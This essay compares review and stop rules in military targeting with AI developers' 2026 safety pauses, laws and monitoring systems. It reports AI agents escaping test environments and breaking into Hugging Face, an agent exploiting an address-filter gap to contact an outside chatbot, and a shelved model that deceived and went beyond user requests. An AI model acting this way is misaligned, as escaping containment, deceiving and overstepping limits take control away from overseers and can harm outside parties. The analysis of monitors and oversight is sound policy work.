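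The early evidence on publication delays is mixed. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that members of Congress were still demanding the Minab findings more than four months after the strike. On 26 August, OpenAI published an account of the July break-in at Hugging Face. That counts against the argument, though OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about an attack on another company. The Australian government learned about the Medicare breach some three months later, which supports the argument. The most useful cases will be those in which only the developer knows that something went wrong. Outsiders will learn how long the developer waited only if it eventually publishes the date its staff found out.

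## Review rules that hold under pressure

Skipping a check saves time immediately, while a missed error may do no harm for months and then harm someone else. People are more likely to follow a review rule under time pressure if skipping the check also has an immediate downside. The British-led shifts over Iraq in 2003 resisted the pressure without such a rule, but a force can't count on always having cautious people on duty.

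### Five ways to protect a check

| Design | How it works | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | Work halts until someone clears the problem | They switch off a trigger that gives too many false alarms |
| Volume limit | The number of cases can't exceed what the reviewers can check properly | They relabel cases as exempt, or lower the standard for a proper check |
| Independent reviewer | The reviewer doesn't report to the person who wants speed | They withhold information or find a more agreeable reviewer |
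| Signed override | Anyone who goes ahead despite a warning signs, gives a reason and answers for it later | They sign hundreds at once, or nobody examines the reasons |
| Random re-check | A second reviewer repeats a sample of the approved cases | They dismiss the errors found as bad luck |

A stop may contain the same information as a warning, but it halts the work until someone responds. The alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike were warnings, so commanders could proceed without anyone looking at the buildings again.

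A stop needs a selective trigger. If it holds back 100 of 1,000 targets and each takes an hour to recheck, twenty reviewers working ten-hour days could clear them in half a day. If a broader trigger holds back 900, they need four and a half days, and the commander has a good argument for switching it off.

A volume limit turns the formula for time per case around:

cases per day = reviewers × hours × 60 ÷ minimum minutes per case

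With a minimum of 60 minutes per case, the same 20 reviewers can handle 200 cases a day. A commander who wants 1,000 must find 80 more reviewers or openly lower the minimum to 12 minutes. A force that loses half its reviewers can normally keep its pace by shortening each check, but under the volume limit it has to slow down, which gives the people who want speed a reason to hire. An AI developer makes few releases, so a sensible equivalent would be to close the open safety questions about one model before releasing the next.

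A reviewer's independence depends largely on who can replace or overrule them. Talon Anvil reportedly asked for a different analyst when one didn't see a weapon. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders, but the company has since brought in outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organisations, including METR, whose staff will work inside OpenAI, and sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors don't depend on OpenAI for promotion, but they can protect a review only if their objections can cause a delay.

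If a commander needs three minutes to sign an override and write down why one target can't wait, doing so for 500 targets takes 25 hours, so the commander has to choose which ones are urgent. A signed record would also have helped show whether the commanders before Minab acted out of hurry or habit.

Random re-checks find patterns more reliably than they prevent individual mistakes. On the busy day in the earlier worked example, 27 errors got through among 1,000 folders. If an unhurried team re-examines 50 approved folders and recognises every error it sees, its chance of finding at least one is

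1 − 0.973⁵⁰ ≈ 75 per cent.

After two such days the chance is 94 per cent. Nearly all the errors still get through on the first day, but managers soon learn roughly how many the ordinary review misses.

### An order that reduced air strikes in Afghanistan

In a tactical directive issued on 2 July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of international forces in Afghanistan, told leaders at all levels to scrutinise and limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. He argued that his forces could win battles and still lose the war if they turned the population against them. Troops could still call in aircraft to defend themselves when they had no other option.

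The directive mostly worked by reducing demand. McChrystal didn't ask reviewers to keep up with the strikes, but asked troops to request fewer of them and, where they could, to leave the area instead. The UN mission in Afghanistan counted these deaths in its annual reports:

| Year | Civilians killed by Afghan government and international forces | Killed in air strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 828 | 552 |
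| 2009 | 596 | 359 |
| 2010 | 440 | 171 |

Civilian deaths in air strikes fell by 69 per cent in two years, while the number of American troops roughly tripled. The 2009 directive doesn't account for the whole decline, because McChrystal's predecessor had issued similar orders and the directive covered only half of that year. The war did not become safer for civilians overall, because insurgents killed more of them each year.

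Many soldiers complained that the directive put them in danger. American deaths rose from about 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010, but the number of troops grew by a similar proportion, so by this crude measure the risk to each soldier hardly changed. Larry Lewis, who had worked on an official study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, reviewed the question for the Joint Staff in *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013). He found that forces there had reduced civilian casualties with no apparent loss of effectiveness or of their own safety.

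Restraint may have helped them. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), Condra, Felter and colleagues estimated that avoiding one typical incident, in which international forces killed two civilians, would prevent about six attacks in an average-sized district over the next six weeks.

The directive failed in two opposite ways within a week. On 4 September 2009, a German colonel in Kunduz wanted to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. To get aircraft, he falsely reported that his troops were in contact with the enemy. The pilots offered to fly low over the crowd first as a warning, but he declined, and the strike killed dozens of civilians. Talon Anvil later used the self-defence label in much the same way.

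Four days later, insurgents ambushed American and Afghan troops in the village of Ganjgal. The troops repeatedly asked for artillery and air support, and officers at the command post refused or delayed it. Five Americans died as a result of the battle. A military investigation blamed negligent leadership at the command post. The directive allowed for self-defence, but officers who fear punishment for harming civilians may become too cautious to use an exception that plainly applies.

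General David Petraeus, who succeeded McChrystal in 2010, kept the limits on air strikes but forbade lower commanders from adding stricter ones without his approval. This sensibly addressed the excessive caution without widening the exception that the colonel in Kunduz had abused.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm plan

The Afghan directive applied to one war. In August 2022, after journalists had exposed many of the failures in Iraq, Syria and Kabul, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved the *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, which covered the whole US military and set 11 objectives to be reached over several years.

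Several of the plan's measures addressed faults that Azmat Khan had found in the casualty files. Commands would get specialists who studied where civilians lived and how they moved. "Red teams" would question whether a target was what its folder described, which might have helped the reviewers in Mosul who decided that children were only passing through. The Pentagon would also standardise its investigations and keep the results in one database, so that reviewers could learn from them.

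Most of this depended on people. In December 2023, the Pentagon turned much of the plan into a standing instruction, but the specialists it hired only advised commanders, who still made the decisions. If a command lost its specialists, it could keep striking at the same rate.

That is roughly what happened when Hegseth cut the positions in 2025. Congress had put the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law, but the law didn't preserve enough staff to do the center's work. McChrystal's directive was easier to maintain because it needed no new office. The commander whose campaign it restrained also supported it, as did his successor. The 2022 plan lost its leadership support when a new defense secretary took over.

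If the targeting software had kept every target with outdated intelligence off the list until someone rechecked it, cutting reviewers would have delayed strikes. Hegseth could still have ordered this block removed, but that would have been a specific decision about old intelligence, attributable to him.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI actually stopped work in both of its 2026 pauses, and some of the stops were expensive. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company halted research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It let each kind of work resume only after checking it.

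A second alarm came on 7 August, when an evaluation led OpenAI to determine that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, and it released the model two days later with stronger safeguards.

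The August document also contained a stop rule. When monitoring software finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The commanders before Minab, by contrast, treated uncertainty as a reason to proceed.

The rule was soon tested. On 20 September, an agent in training was answering a research question with what should have been an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the internet address filter and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and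 a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the stop came about two hours late. Detection worked well and somebody was on duty, but the decision deadline didn't ensure that the run stopped on time.

OpenAI says the wider pause in training and evaluating its most capable models lasted from 20 September to 1 October. In its first report, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI said it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest, so the full pause may have started a few days later. The pause evidently didn't cover every release, because GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came out on 22 September.

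OpenAI described the repairs in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. A central system called Control Room can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build one into a particular program (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). If Control Room itself fails, the output of frontier research models stops too.

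This is the best feature of the design because when the safety system fails, the company now loses working time, and no model is left running unsupervised. However, the 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. The company says monitoring automatically pauses the work if a model reaches the internet, which should remove the wait for a person to decide.

The November document also requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. The review before employee use is important because the models employees use can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Under the older framework, most attention went to the public release.

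### Stops after an incident and stops before one

A pause after an incident is good evidence that a company can respond, but weak evidence that its earlier review worked, because an effective review would have found the gap before the incident. In the September case, OpenAI admitted that it had assumed in its safety case "that the model could not access the live internet". It made that assumption two months after agents had broken out of another supposedly isolated environment.

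Still, OpenAI's response improved. In July, the company began treating the break-in as a security incident only after a shared service that the agents were misusing went down. In September, software detected the escape within minutes, and the company decided not to resume training that model. Fast detection limits the damage from errors that earlier review misses, though it helps much less when the first mistake is irreversible, as it was in Minab.

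The August pause is a mixed case. The break-in came first, but the evaluation of Astra's hacking ability was the kind of prior review promised in the framework. It led to stricter security before the model went on sale.

The most convincing example of prior review is GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Staff found these faults in internal tests, before they had harmed anyone outside the company.

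The decision also came at an awkward time, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026), so the company gave up something customers would have wanted.

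OpenAI's decision to cancel the model counts against the prediction that competitive pressure makes review a formality. But the decision came eight days after the September escape, when journalists and politicians were already watching closely. A similar decision after a quiet year, with a rival's launch due the same week, would be stronger evidence.

### What outside rules require

Three American states have passed laws on the largest AI developers, and the federal government has a voluntary arrangement. They differ in whether anyone has to examine a model or only has to publish something about it.

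| Rule | Date | Before a release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A published safety framework and a report on the model | Incident reports within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A published safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Documents similar to California's | An independent audit every year from 2028 |
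| Federal framework | Ordered in June 2026 | Government access up to 30 days ahead, if the developer agrees | No published duties |

California mostly requires documents, but it also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and it can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. This directly addresses decoupling between a developer's framework and its practice. The law does much less about weak promises, because a developer can loosen its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

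New York's law carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature passed an earlier version in 2025 that would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban's reach would have depended on how courts read "unreasonable". Lawmakers removed the ban when they agreed on the final text with the governor.

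The fines are small for companies of this size. New York applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company earns at least

$500 million ÷ 365 ≈ $1.4 million a day,

so the maximum first fine is less than one day's revenue even for the smallest of them. A developer that gains several weeks on a rival by breaking a promise could easily afford it. Publicity or a court order may deter it more. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped testing environments, and it wants the court to order safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

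Illinois is the first state to require an outside check, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The state's annual audit, like a late examination of overrides, looks back at decisions already made. With a new top model every 72 days, each audit would cover about five models. The auditor can't hold back any of them, but staff who know an outsider will read the files have more reason to do their own checks and write down their doubts.

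Rules tied to release also miss dangerous models that are never released. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. OpenAI's framework for the California and European rules covers its released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where they might get round human oversight. California does require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in internal use, but this is another requirement to submit documents.

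The federal framework comes closest to a check before release, because government testers can examine the model itself. It is also the least predictable. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the June order disclaims any licensing requirement and that the government hadn't published the details of the process by August. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

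A government that can take a model off the market for 19 days has more power over releases than any of the state laws provides. But without published criteria, developers can't prepare for the test, and outsiders can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

### What firm rules cost

OpenAI reports that its new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitored work uses roughly 20 per cent more computing power. OpenAI could probably afford the pauses themselves. If the two-week and 11-day pauses had delayed all of the company's growth by their full length, and revenue was growing 3.5-fold a year, its revenue would be about 8 per cent lower than without them. The true loss must be smaller, because OpenAI kept selling its existing models and released new ones.

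In war, a hard stop needs an exception for urgent targets, such as a rocket launcher about to fire. Kunduz and Talon Anvil suggest that the exception needs its own safeguard, such as an automatic check afterward of whether any troops were really in danger. That check would not delay the crew. When the target is a fixed building, a hard stop would rarely mean losing it.

The hardest problem to avoid is losing ground to rivals that don't follow the same rules. Smaller developers fall below the revenue thresholds in the state laws, and American states have little power over a foreign company whose model anyone can download. OpenAI wants all leading developers to prove their safeguards work before their models pass agreed limits, beginning with how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

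Competitors who agree to slow down may also violate laws against collusion. TechSpot reports that the chief executives' calls for a slower pace have already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A government could set the limits instead. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* partly supports this by asking for public institutions that can test models before release. OpenAI's proposal for shared checks doesn't yet specify where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.
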